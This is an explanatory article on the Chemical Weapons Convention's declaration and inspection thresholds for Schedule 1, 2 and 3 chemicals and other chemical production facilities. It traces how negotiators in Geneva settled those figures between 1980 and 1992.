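# Quantity thresholds for declaration and inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

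## What the Convention asks of the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. Governments concluded it in Paris in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* reports that 193 states are members and that Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the treaty's system of reports and inspections.

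The Convention's system of declarations and inspections covers the chemical industry as well as arsenals. Companies that make or use more than a set quantity of certain chemicals in a year must report it through their governments, and OPCW inspectors may visit the larger operations. These thresholds range from one kilogram to 200 tonnes and largely determine which factories the OPCW knows about and which of those its inspectors can routinely enter.

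### Dual use and the general purpose criterion

Thiodiglycol shows why a weapons treaty needs rules for ordinary factories. Manufacturers use it in ball-point ink, textile printing and photographic developing solutions. It is also one step away from mustard gas, a blistering agent, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988) noted beneath a trade-magazine advertisement for it. Arms controllers call such chemicals dual-use. Banning thiodiglycol would hurt ink makers, but leaving it out of the treaty would leave a short route to mustard gas unmonitored.

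The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Precursors are reactants from which someone could make a toxic chemical. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.

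The criterion covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists. Chlorine, for example, becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare or in any other deliberate act meant to harm, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explained during the OPCW's investigation of the attack on Douma in Syria. The criterion also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet, which no list could include.

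Inspectors cannot observe purpose directly, but they can check the other half of the criterion, type and quantity, by seeing whether a plant holds the chemicals its business needs in amounts that fit its sales. That check depends on knowing beforehand which plants hold which chemicals, but requiring every workshop to report every toxic chemical would overwhelm the OPCW with paperwork and antagonise the industry whose cooperation it needs. Article VI of the treaty protects the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. It also requires the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff, to avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activity, and requires states to apply the rules without hampering economic development.

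The treaty lists the chemicals that need routine monitoring and sets quantity thresholds that exempt small users. The lists and thresholds govern only monitoring. A note at the head of the lists states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and the ban on such weapons applies to every factory, including those that fall below every threshold.

### Three Schedules and a fourth group

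The treaty's lists of chemicals are called Schedules. Under its guidelines, a chemical's placement on a Schedule depends on the danger it poses, weighed against the scale of its legitimate trade.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have a record as weapons, or a high potential to become them, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, the mustard agents, the toxin ricin and a few immediate precursors.

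Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and are not produced by industry in large commercial quantities. Part A contains three toxic chemicals. One of them, the incapacitating agent BZ, has an asterisk in the text and much lower thresholds than the rest, so official documents call it "2A*". Part B contains precursors such as thiodiglycol.

Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry may produce in bulk but that have been used as weapons, could be used as weapons, or are important in making them. It includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which were weapons in the First World War and are now industrial commodities, and triethanolamine, which is a chemical weapons precursor.

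The fourth group is broad and has no list. It covers every discrete organic chemical (DOC) outside the Schedules, meaning any carbon compound identifiable by name, except carbon's oxides and sulfides and metal carbonates. The concern is the equipment, since a plant that makes one complicated organic molecule may be able to make another. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that expect a visit, gives "versatile production capabilities" as the reason these sites are relevant. Unlisted organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, known as PSF chemicals, have a lower declaration threshold. The treaty does not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear from the Schedules, which include sarin (phosphorus and fluorine), VX (phosphorus and sulfur) and mustard gas (sulfur). A site that a state declares for its unlisted chemicals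 is called an "other chemical production facility", or OCPF.

The activities that count also differ by group. For Schedule 2 a state must consider production (forming the chemical by a reaction), processing (a physical step, such as blending or purifying, that does not turn it into another chemical) and consumption (converting it into another chemical by a reaction). An ink maker that buys thiodiglycol and blends it is therefore processing a Schedule 2 chemical. For Schedule 3 only production counts towards a site declaration, so a firm that makes phosgene has a site to declare, but a customer that reacts it into something else does not. For unlisted chemicals, only production by synthesis counts.

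### From company to inspector

The members of the treaty are states, so companies have no direct obligations to the OPCW. Each state must designate a National Authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW on its behalf, and pass any domestic law needed to make its companies cooperate. In Britain, the office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives it powers to demand information and to prosecute.

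In the UK, a firm registers on the National Authority's online database and files up to three kinds of return. The first covers its activities in the past calendar year, the second covers those it expects in the next, and the third contributes to aggregate national data, the national totals that each state sends to the OPCW for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. Because those totals include small amounts, the UK government asks firms to report any quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical that they produce, process, consume, import or export, and any quantity of a Schedule 3 chemical that they produce, import or export. Universities and government bodies also supply data, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

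The National Authority compiles the returns and forwards them to the OPCW. Its declaration of past activities must arrive within 90 days after the end of the year. The forecast for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals is due at least 60 days before the year begins. If a company later plans additional activities, the state must declare them at least five days before they start.

The Technical Secretariat selects which sites to visit from those that exceed the inspection threshold. It gives the state at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at a Schedule 2 site and at least 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or an OCPF. In Britain, the National Authority telephones the company as soon as it receives notice, and sends an escort team. Two to four inspectors usually come. They may stay up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and up to 24 hours at the others, unless both sides agree to an extension.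 They check the declaration against the plant and its records, and check that no undeclared Schedule 1 chemical is present. A site whose firm files only the return for national totals receives no routine inspection.

### What counts as a plant

Applying a quantity threshold requires defining where the quantity is measured. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part I*, which contains the definitions for the treaty's technical rules, distinguishes three levels. A plant site is one or more plants in one place under one operational control, together with their shared offices, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building within the site that contains one or more units. A unit is the set of equipment, including vessels, needed to produce, process or consume a chemical.

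States declare and inspectors visit whole plant sites, but the quantity thresholds often apply to individual plants within them. A site must be declared under Schedule 2 when at least one of its plants exceeds the threshold for a chemical. The threshold for PSF chemicals also applies to each plant separately. For unlisted organic chemicals in general, the state instead adds up everything the site has synthesised. A site that made 90 tonnes each of three such chemicals has made 270 tonnes in total, which exceeds the 200-tonne threshold even though no single chemical does.

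### One quantity to report, another to inspect

For most chemicals, the treaty sets two thresholds, which negotiators in Geneva settled. Above the declaration threshold, the state must report the site. Above the inspection threshold, which is usually higher, the site is open to routine inspection. Official texts also call this the verification threshold. Each figure is a yearly quantity that a site or plant must exceed. A tonne is 1,000 kilograms.

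| Group | What counts | Declaration threshold | Inspection threshold | Calendar years that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 2A* (BZ) | Production, processing or consumption at a plant | 1 kg | 10 kg | Any of the previous three, or the next |
| Other Schedule 2A | Same | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Same |
| Schedule 2B | Same | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes of one chemical at a plant | 200 tonnes at the site, adding together the Schedule 3 chemicals above 30 tonnes | The previous or the next |
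| Unlisted organic chemicals | Production by synthesis, whole site | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total | The previous |
| PSF chemicals | Production by synthesis at a plant | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical | The previous |

If a plant consumes three tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year, its state must declare the site's name and location, the amount and the purpose to the OPCW, but the site is not subject to routine inspection. At 12 tonnes, it is. Under the Schedule 2 rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VII*, a plant that used 12 tonnes in 2023 and none since remains open to inspection until the end of 2026, because 2023 is still one of the previous three calendar years.

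The treaty does not explain why it sets separate thresholds for declaration and inspection, but the difference in burden suggests a reason. A declaration requires some paperwork from a company. An inspection takes days of staff time, brings foreign officials close to commercial secrets and draws on the OPCW's budget. With separate thresholds, states could agree to wide reporting without agreeing to equally wide access for inspectors.

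The inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold under Schedule 2, and between six and seven times under Schedule 3. Schedule 3 declarations are also less precise. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VIII* requires production to be declared only in bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, whereas a Schedule 2 declaration gives the amount.

For unlisted organic chemicals, the declaration and inspection thresholds are the same, so a site that makes more than 200 tonnes in total must be declared and can be inspected. Its declaration is also the least detailed of all, since the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part IX* requires the site's main activities, an approximate number of plants and a broad band of output, but not the names of the chemicals. The separate 200-tonne inspection threshold for PSF chemicals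 seems to add no sites, because PSF chemicals are unlisted organic chemicals and any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes of one already puts its site over the general threshold. The 30-tonne threshold matters more, because it requires declarations from smaller PSF producers that inspectors do not routinely visit.

Even a site below the thresholds can legally be inspected, because any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. According to the UK government, however, no state has yet requested one. In practice, therefore, OPCW inspectors have seen only civil industrial sites above the inspection threshold.

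### Schedule 1 and its ceilings

For Schedule 1 chemicals, the main figures are instead limits on how much a state may have, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Verification Annex, Part VI*. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means work such as testing defences against chemical attack. Its total holdings for these purposes may not exceed one tonne at any time, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year, whether by production, transfer from another member or withdrawal from old weapons stocks.

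The Annex also restricts where these chemicals can be made. A state must generally make them at a "single small-scale facility" that it approves and declares. It may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. For research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, it may approve further facilities, each of which can make more than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories that synthesise less than 100 g a year for these civil purposes do not have to declare and are not routinely inspected. This exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory that wants even a few grams of its own sarin must make it at one of the declared facilities.

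The OPCW systematically verifies every declared Schedule 1 production facility through on-site inspections and monitoring instruments, however little the facility makes. The amount affects only how often and how closely inspectors look. The rules are this strict because Schedule 1 is for chemicals with almost no peaceful use. These chemicals have no large legitimate trade to protect, and a few kilograms of nerve agent pose a far greater threat than a few kilograms of phosgene. A higher threshold for inspection makes sense for chemicals traded legitimately in thousands of tonnes, because the OPCW has limited capacity for inspections. States must also give the OPCW a technical description of a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before it starts work.

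National law can cover smaller quantities than the treaty does. Britain requires a licence to produce, possess or use any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical, with limited exemptions for uses such as certain cancer treatments and test kits for shellfish poisoning. Officials visit the applicant's laboratory before granting a licence. The UK government reports that no industrial facility in the country makes Schedule 1 chemicals in quantities that the Convention requires it to declare.

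## How the figures were negotiated, 1980–1992

Governments negotiated the thresholds in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for arms treaties in Geneva. Its members had discussed a ban on chemical weapons unsystematically through the 1970s. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, dates the quickening of the talks to 1980, when the Conference set up a special committee on the subject.

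In 1984 the committee agreed on the structure of a joint draft, which it then revised session after session. Negotiators called it the rolling text. They put rival figures or wordings in square brackets, left dots where they had no figure yet, and used footnotes to record reservations, usually without naming the government concerned. Each report to the Conference on Disarmament attached the current draft as one appendix and unfinished papers as another, a practice already in place by the 1988 session. Successive versions therefore show when governments were still arguing about a quantity and when they had agreed on it, but they give very few reasons for the figures.

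### Agreeing to let inspectors in

Governments had little basis for bargaining over which plants inspectors could visit until 1987, when they first agreed to admit inspectors.

The Soviet Union submitted a draft, *Basic Provisions*, in 1982. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a Soviet government account on the Marxists Internet Archive, describes it as the most comprehensive proposal under discussion and a product of earlier Soviet-American talks. Meanwhile, the United States set out to show that international inspection was practical. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), 50 diplomats from 30 countries attended a verification workshop in November 1983 at Tooele, Utah, where the US had a test plant for destroying chemical weapons. The Soviet Union and its allies, except Romania, declined the invitation.

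On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a full US draft treaty in Geneva. Its best-known feature was an "open invitation", under which states would agree in advance to open military sites to international inspectors at short notice. In a text held in the Marxists Internet Archive, the Soviet government accused the United States of departing from its earlier positions and of presenting the draft to prevent further progress.

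The Soviet-led Socialist Group later changed its position, and in 1987 the negotiators accepted the principle of mandatory international on-site inspection. Bernauer reports that work on the industry rules then progressed rapidly.

In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups according to the risk each posed to the treaty, with different reports and checks for each group. The committee discussed the proposal in 1986 and used its basic approach in the draft treaty. Risk depended on how toxic a chemical was and what it could be used for. Negotiators also considered how much listing a chemical would disrupt its peaceful uses.

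One argument for grading was workload. Bernauer expected that inspectors might have to monitor thousands of installations, and argued that applying the same procedures to every relevant chemical would waste resources and might be impossible. Some experts thought the treaty would be harder to verify than any earlier arms agreement. Nuclear safeguards offered only limited guidance because so many ordinary factories handle dual-use chemicals.

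Grading the chemicals into schedules left many of the rules undecided. By the end of 1989 the negotiators had agreed on reports, inspections and a production limit for Schedule 1, and on reports and inspections for Part A of Schedule 2. They had agreed on nothing for Part B of Schedule 2, and on reports but not inspections for Schedule 3.

### The figures in August 1991

Political pressure to finish grew in 1991. In May the US President announced an initiative to complete the negotiations, and in June the Conference told the committee to strive for a final agreement by 1992. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991), dated 27 August, contains the rolling text as it then stood.

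The Schedule 1 quantities already matched those in the final treaty, from the one-tonne national ceiling down to the 100 g exemption for laboratories. A footnote recorded the view that states should produce no more than 10 g a year of certain "ultratoxic" substances, which the negotiators had yet to identify, but the treaty did not include this limit.

For chemicals in Part A of Schedule 2, a state would declare any facility that had produced, processed or consumed more than one tonne in any of the previous three years. If the amount exceeded ten tonnes in 12 months, the facility would be open to routine inspection. Footnotes show that these figures were not quite settled. The negotiators wanted to look again at how the one-tonne threshold would work over a three-year period, and one delegation wanted to base the thresholds on production capacity instead of quantities made or used.

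Part B was much less advanced. The whole clause was in brackets and contained three rival declaration thresholds of 10 kg, 100 kg and 1,000 kg. The draft had no inspection threshold for Part B. The United Kingdom had submitted a paper on thresholds for this part of the Schedule two weeks before the report appeared.

Schedule 3 had a 30-tonne declaration threshold but no routine inspections. Some delegations wanted inspectors to be able to make a "spot-check" on a site when needed to verify what a state had reported. Others thought the articles on national enforcement, the new organisation and consultation between governments (which included challenge inspections) were enough.

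The three technical annexes set no figure for plants that handled only unlisted chemicals. An alternative version of Article VI, printed after the annexes, referred to "other facilities specified under Annex 3" but did not specify any.

### What changed by the summer of 1992

The rolling text was revised again in January (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). The committee's chairman then stopped revising that heavily bracketed text and began issuing complete drafts of the treaty. One of these, the *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* of 22 June (WP.400/Rev.1; Conference on Disarmament, 1992), has a figure for every class of chemical. On 10 August the chairman issued a revised version with the same thresholds (WP.400/Rev.2; Conference on Disarmament, 1992).

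The two parts of Schedule 2 appear to have changed places after 1991. The 1991 text requires Schedule 1 facilities to report the precursors they use that are "listed in Schedules 1, 2, Part A or 3", so Part A must have contained the precursors, and Part B presumably contained the toxic chemicals. In the treaty, the toxic chemicals are in Part A and the precursors are in Part B. The figures for precursors did not change, but comparing Part A in the two texts would make the rules for precursors seem to have become ten times stricter.

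| Class of chemical | Rolling text, August 1991 | Both 1992 drafts, and the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | One tonne held by a state; one tonne acquired in a year | Same |
| Schedule 2 precursors | Declare above 1 tonne; inspect above 10 tonnes | Same |
| Schedule 2 toxic chemicals | Declare above 10, 100 or 1,000 kg (all in brackets); no inspection figure | Declare above 100 kg; inspect above 1 tonne |
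| BZ | No separate figure under Schedule 2 | Declare above 1 kg; inspect above 10 kg |
| Schedule 3 | Declare above 30 tonnes; no routine inspection | Declare above 30 tonnes; inspect above 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | No figure | Declare and inspect above 200 tonnes in total |
| PSF chemicals | No figure | Declare above 30 tonnes of one chemical; inspect above 200 tonnes |

For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the negotiators chose the middle of the three bracketed figures as the declaration threshold and set the inspection threshold at ten times that amount, the ratio they already had for precursors. They also gave both parts of the schedule the same reference period. In 1991, the clause for Part A had covered the previous three years, but the bracketed clause for Part B had covered only one.

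The Schedule 3 threshold stayed at 30 tonnes, but it applied to fewer activities. In the 1991 draft it covered facilities that produced, processed, consumed or transferred a listed chemical, and in the 1992 draft it covered only production. This removed the chemical industry's customers from site declarations, while the larger producers became open to inspection. Negotiators seem to have accepted fewer declared sites in exchange for closer scrutiny of the larger producers, although neither draft describes the change as a trade. In their national totals, states would no longer report processing and consumption, but they would report the remaining activities without a 30-tonne minimum.

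Companies declare Schedule 3 production as a range. In the June draft, the lowest ranges were 30 to 100 tonnes and 100 to 1,000 tonnes, so a site that made 150 tonnes of phosgene would have reported the same range as one that made 900, although only the larger was above the 200-tonne threshold for inspection. In the August draft, the negotiators moved the boundary from 100 to 200 tonnes. For a site with one Schedule 3 chemical, the declaration alone would now show whether inspectors could visit.

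The June draft referred to "agreed guidelines" on when a state must declare mixtures containing a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. The August draft specified that the Conference of the States Parties, the future meeting of all the treaty's members, would consider and approve those guidelines. The negotiators in Geneva fixed the tonnages but left the low-concentration limits for later.

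The quantity thresholds did not apply to plant sites that had made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946. States would have to declare these sites however little they had made. In 1991 the starting date was still in brackets, alongside an alternative of 15 years before the treaty's entry into force, and a footnote recorded the view that the rule for Schedule 3 needed a minimum quantity. The 1992 drafts used the 1946 date and set no minimum.

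The committee's final report, *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (Conference on Disarmament, 1992), followed on 26 August and contained the text of the Convention. The treaty that governments signed in January 1993 has the same thresholds as the chairman's drafts.

### What counts as a militarily significant quantity

A footnote to the Schedule 2 rules in the Conference on Disarmament's 1991 text records a suggestion that thresholds should relate to "militarily significant quantities" of the chemicals concerned. Under this approach, a supply too small to affect a battle would need no routine monitoring, and inspectors could concentrate on plants able to make a militarily useful stock.

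The footnote gives no number. The closest figure elsewhere in the drafts is one tonne, which appears in several places that concern agents rather than precursors. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility, which a state must declare and destroy, covers equipment for making Schedule 1 chemicals or any other weapons chemical "that has no use, above 1 tonne per year" for permitted purposes in the country. It exempts facilities with a capacity below one tonne. The treaty text reproduced by India's National Authority, the NACWC, has the same one-tonne threshold. The negotiators may well have regarded a tonne of agent as roughly the point at which a stock becomes militarily significant, but the drafts contain no explanation of the figure.

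To derive a precursor threshold from a militarily significant quantity of agent, someone would have to estimate how much agent a given weight of the precursor can yield, then decide what share of the militarily significant quantity a single plant could handle unobserved. The figures in the treaty do not look like the product of that calculation. All the precursors in Schedule 2 have the same thresholds, although their yields differ, and every Schedule 2 threshold is a power of ten. Separate calculations for each chemical would have produced less uniform numbers. The negotiators may have used rough estimates of military need to choose between 100 kg and a tonne, but the technical rules in the 1991 text and the 1992 drafts contain no derivation for any of the tonnages.

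Military significance is an even weaker explanation for Schedule 3. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have themselves served as weapons, so they need no conversion into an agent. Yet a plant can make 30 tonnes before its state must declare it, thirty times the amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that an entire country may hold. Part of the gap reflects the far greater potency of nerve agents. The rest must come from the scale of ordinary trade, since a one-tonne threshold would require declarations from a great many routine producers. According to a 1991 footnote, one delegation thought the 30-tonne figure would have to change if the list of Schedule 3 chemicals changed, which makes sense if the figure depended on how much of those chemicals industry makes.

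Negotiators also disagreed about whether to measure annual output or production capacity. The delegation that preferred capacity had a reasonable argument, because a plant that makes little this year may be able to make much more next year. Other footnotes describe the related problem of a plant with more capacity for a Schedule 2 chemical than its business needs. An inspector cannot detect such spare capacity from annual output. But output is easier to establish from a company's records, and capacity depends on how the operator sets up and runs the equipment.

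The 1992 drafts base the thresholds on actual quantities, but a Schedule 2 declaration must also give the plant's production capacity. Inspectors take this capacity into account when they assess how often and how closely the site needs inspection.

Bernauer describes the thresholds in the 1989 text as quantities beyond which permitted purposes "could not" justify production of certain chemicals, so that anyone who exceeded them might count as making weapons. In the final treaty, only the Schedule 1 limits work like that. A company may exceed a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 threshold, but its state must then submit a declaration to the OPCW or accept an inspection.

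### The cost of inspection and the trial runs

The other way to set a threshold is to start from how much work inspectors can do. The work in a year is roughly the number of sites above the threshold multiplied by the visits to each site, the inspectors on each visit and the days they stay. Using invented figures, 500 sites each visited once by four inspectors for four days would require 8,000 inspector-days. Raising the threshold to leave 250 sites would halve the work, as would shortening visits to two days.

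In the 1980s nobody had good figures for the resources that verification would need. Canada (1987) studied the organisation that would have to verify the ban and found its resource needs the hardest thing to quantify without trial inspections of existing facilities. Canada submitted a quantitative study of the future inspectorate in August 1990, and the United States followed with estimates of staffing and cost a year later. The rolling text still had a footnote then that the entire problem of the organisation's costs needed consideration.

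The trial inspections began in the late 1980s and had become numerous by 1991. The Conference on Disarmament's 1991 report lists thirteen papers on them from the twelve months up to August 1991. The papers came from Canada, France, Germany, Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland, the Soviet Union, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The French paper on an industrial facility and the Spanish one on the civil chemical industry concerned the kind of site that Article VI covers. So did a British series at civil chemical plants and a German exercise at a large one.

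More than half of the thirteen papers, however, dealt with inspections on challenge or on request. Another government's suspicion triggers a challenge inspection, whatever the site's tonnage. Such exercises could show how a team inspects a complicated plant and how a company protects its secrets during the visit, but not how large a plant should be before inspectors visit routinely.

The effect of limited resources is easier to see in the rules around the thresholds. In 1991 the notice period for a Schedule 2 inspection was undecided, with 48 hours and 12 hours both in brackets, and one delegation had suggested between one and five inspections of a facility each year. The Conference on Disarmament's June 1992 draft set the notice period at 48 hours and limited inspections to two per site a year. It also made verification of each class of site a separate item in the organisation's budget.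 For the first three years, the Technical Secretariat would give priority to initial inspections of Schedule 2 sites.

These limits reduce the work of inspection without changing a threshold, so the negotiators could leave the precursor figures alone while they argued about how much inspections should burden companies and the budget. None of the clauses links a tonnage to an expected number of sites, so the drafts do not show how much higher or lower the thresholds might have been with a different inspectorate.

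### Trade secrets and the role of industry

Chemical companies entered the negotiations late. Bernauer dates the growing involvement of Western industry to 1986 and 1987, when mandatory inspection became likely. Companies and their governments worried that inspectors would learn about production plans, process designs and customers, and that competitors would profit from the information. Much of the value of a chemical process lies in details that companies keep secret rather than patent.

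Socialist governments shared the West's worry, and Argentina, Brazil and India raised it repeatedly. Bernauer describes these three as regional powers that were developing a chemical industry and plants for reprocessing nuclear material. Delegations recognised that the same treaty language could protect both commercial and state secrets, which gave governments with quite different interests a common reason to want limits on what inspectors could see and pass on.

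In 1989 the negotiators drafted a separate annex on confidential information, their main means of protecting what states and companies disclosed. It made the head of the Technical Secretariat responsible for this protection. A special unit would check incoming documents for confidential material. An accompanying paper proposed four levels of access, from information the organisation could publish to the most sensitive.

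In September 1989 governments and industry representatives met in Canberra for a conference on the treaty. Bernauer counts it, along with an intergovernmental conference in Paris that January, among the events that marked a year of rapid progress. Talks with industry continued in Geneva, where the committee met company representatives for three days in June 1991 to discuss the lists of chemicals, the collection of industrial data and the analysis of samples. They also discussed low concentrations and "captive use", which usually means that a plant makes a chemical and consumes it on the same site. Both topics concern how a company counts a quantity, which can matter as much as the threshold itself.

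Secrecy seems to have affected the detail required in declarations more than the tonnage thresholds. In 1991 the negotiators had not decided whether companies should report Schedule 2 amounts exactly or as a range. The 1992 drafts require total amounts for Schedule 2 and only ranges for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals. The inspection rules are also stricter for Schedule 2. At a Schedule 2 site, the state must give access to records as appropriate, and the team must take samples to check for undeclared listed chemicals. At the other sites, the team may take samples, but it sees records only if the inspected state agrees that this will help.

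### Plants that handle no listed chemical

The thresholds for listed chemicals left a gap, because a versatile plant might not normally handle any of those chemicals. Bernauer warned that it might often be possible to convert a peaceful facility to weapons production quickly. Under a system based only on lists, inspectors would routinely visit a company that blended thiodiglycol for ink, but not a more versatile plant nearby.

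Supporters of wider inspection therefore proposed "ad hoc checks", brief visits to plants that had no listed chemicals to declare. An inspector would only need to establish that nobody was making a warfare agent there, without counting the plant's output or following its products to the customer. The possibility of a visit might also deter a government from hiding production in its civil industry, whereas a challenge inspection could deter this only if another state was already suspicious enough to make an accusation.

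Industry feared losing trade secrets, and the proposal extended that risk to many more companies. A phosgene producer could see why a weapons treaty concerned it, but a company that made only unlisted chemicals would have to open its plant because someone else might use the same equipment to make weapons. The process that made the equipment interesting to an inspector might also be the company's most valuable secret.

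Developing states had further reasons for caution. They wanted the treaty to leave room for new chemical industries and for trade in chemicals and equipment. In 1989 the negotiators had still not decided whether to include a clause against hampering economic and technological development, which later became part of Article VI. A broad duty to declare would also require officials who could find and register every relevant plant. States outside the main blocs were organising on verification. In June 1991 Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Yugoslavia submitted a joint paper on how to verify the chemical industry under the treaty.

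The supporters also had to define which plants they meant. In 1991 the committee asked Pierre Canonne of France to lead consultations on the definition of "capable" facilities, and Belgium submitted a paper on that definition and on national registers of plants. A plant's capability is a good measure of the danger it poses, but officials would have had to assess each plant's equipment, and governments could have disputed every result.

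The 1992 drafts instead use annual output, with thresholds of 200 tonnes for a whole site and 30 tonnes for PSF chemicals. Officials can apply this test without examining any equipment, but tonnage is a poor measure of a plant's versatility. A site can exceed the threshold by making one simple product with equipment that is useless for anything else, while a small, adaptable plant falls below it. The drafts correct for this only roughly, through the lower PSF threshold and an exemption for sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons.

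The drafters probably took the PSF thresholds of 30 tonnes for declaration and 200 tonnes for inspection from Schedule 3, though this is an inference. Schedule 3 has the same two thresholds, and the 30-tonne figure was already in its rules in 1991. The drafters also set a combined limit on inspections of the two kinds of site in each country, which suggests that they thought of Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals as one lighter tier of the system.

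### The bargain over timing

The compromise in Part IX of the drafts gave something to each side. States would have to submit a list of their unlisted-chemical sites within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for them, but inspections of those sites would begin only at the start of the fourth year. Each state would have a yearly cap on inspections of its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites combined. Visits would be shorter than at Schedule 2 sites and come with longer notice, and the inspected state could manage access to the plant to protect its secrets. The Conference on Disarmament's August draft also offered governments with small administrations help from the Technical Secretariat in compiling the list of sites.

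The delay fitted the rest of the timetable. The Secretariat had to give priority to initial inspections of Schedule 2 sites, which were supposed to take place within about three years. Inspections of unlisted-chemical sites would begin as that first round was ending. By then the Secretariat would have several years of declarations from which to choose sites, and its inspectors would have practised at sites where they knew what chemical they were looking for.

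The drafters also had to decide what would happen if governments were still divided in the third year. Under the clause they wrote, inspections would start in the fourth year unless the Conference of the States Parties decided otherwise. Supporters could therefore ensure that inspections went ahead by blocking any decision to stop them. If inspections had instead required a decision to begin, the three-year delay could easily have become permanent.

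Before that meeting, the head of the Secretariat would report on experience with the Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 rules and with the declarations of unlisted-chemical sites. The meeting could then divide the available inspections between PSF plants and other plants. It also had to settle how member states might propose sites for inspection, since the negotiators had agreed only that the question needed an answer. A later special session would review the whole system for industry in light of experience.

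The treaty entered into force in April 1997, so its fourth year began at the end of April 2000. That was the first date on which inspectors could routinely enter these plants, almost eight years after the chairman's draft of June 1992.

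## Deciding whether a plant handling a Schedule 2 chemical must declare and can be inspected

Part VII of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the tests for declaring and inspecting Schedule 2 plant sites. They cover more activities and more years than the tests for Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. Paragraph 3 determines when a state must declare a site. Paragraph 12 uses almost the same wording, but with quantities ten times as large, to determine whether inspectors can visit it. Both depend on what each plant did with the chemical, in which calendar years, and how much it handled.

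### Production, processing and consumption

Schedule 2 counts all three activities: production, which includes making the chemical by a biological reaction; processing, which includes diluting it; and consumption.

The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) collects for National Authorities borderline cases that member states have had to settle. A plant that purifies the chemical it has just made is still producing it, but if the crude product goes to a separate plant for purification, that plant is processing it. Repackaging does not count as processing, while destroying the chemical in a waste-treatment system counts as consumption. A plant that recovers the chemical and feeds it back into the process counts the amount present at the start plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses, so it does not count the same material on every pass. A site that only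 imports or exports the chemical has nothing to declare, although its trade enters the national totals. The weight counted is always that of the chemical itself, without packaging, and separate rules exempt some dilute products.

Part VII does not explain why all three activities count, but its inspection aims suggest a reason. Inspectors must check that nobody has diverted a Schedule 2 chemical to a prohibited use. Most of these chemicals are precursors, and turning a precursor into a warfare agent counts as consumption under the treaty. This could happen at a customer's plant, so a system that covered only producers could miss it.

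Tracking the customers for Schedule 2 chemicals is practical because the trade is fairly small. For 2023, member states declared international transfers of about 9,336 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, compared with about 569,311 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals (OPCW, 2025).

### The look-back and the forecast

A plant meets the test if it exceeded the threshold in any one of the previous three calendar years or is forecast to exceed it in the next. Quantities are not averaged or added across years.

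The forecast due by early November of the previous year covers the year in progress, which this formula appears to omit. Under the OPCW's handbook, the five-day rule for additional activities applies to any increase in the forecast amount of a Schedule 2 chemical and to any new plant, chemical or type of activity.

The Schedule 3 rules cover only one past year. The three-year period for Schedule 2 probably reflects how some of these plants work. A plant that makes several products to order may use a precursor one year and not the next, while keeping the same equipment and staff. With a one-year period, it would move in and out of the declaration system. The longer period also suits the pace of inspection. At the end of 2024, 229 Schedule 2 sites were open to inspection, and inspectors had visited 42 that year, so under a one-year rule some sites would have left the list before inspectors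 reached them.

The look-back counts only actual activity. If an operator forecasts 12 tonnes of a precursor and then loses the order, the forecast opens the site to inspection for a time but does not count in later years' look-backs.

### Three tiers and a thousandfold difference

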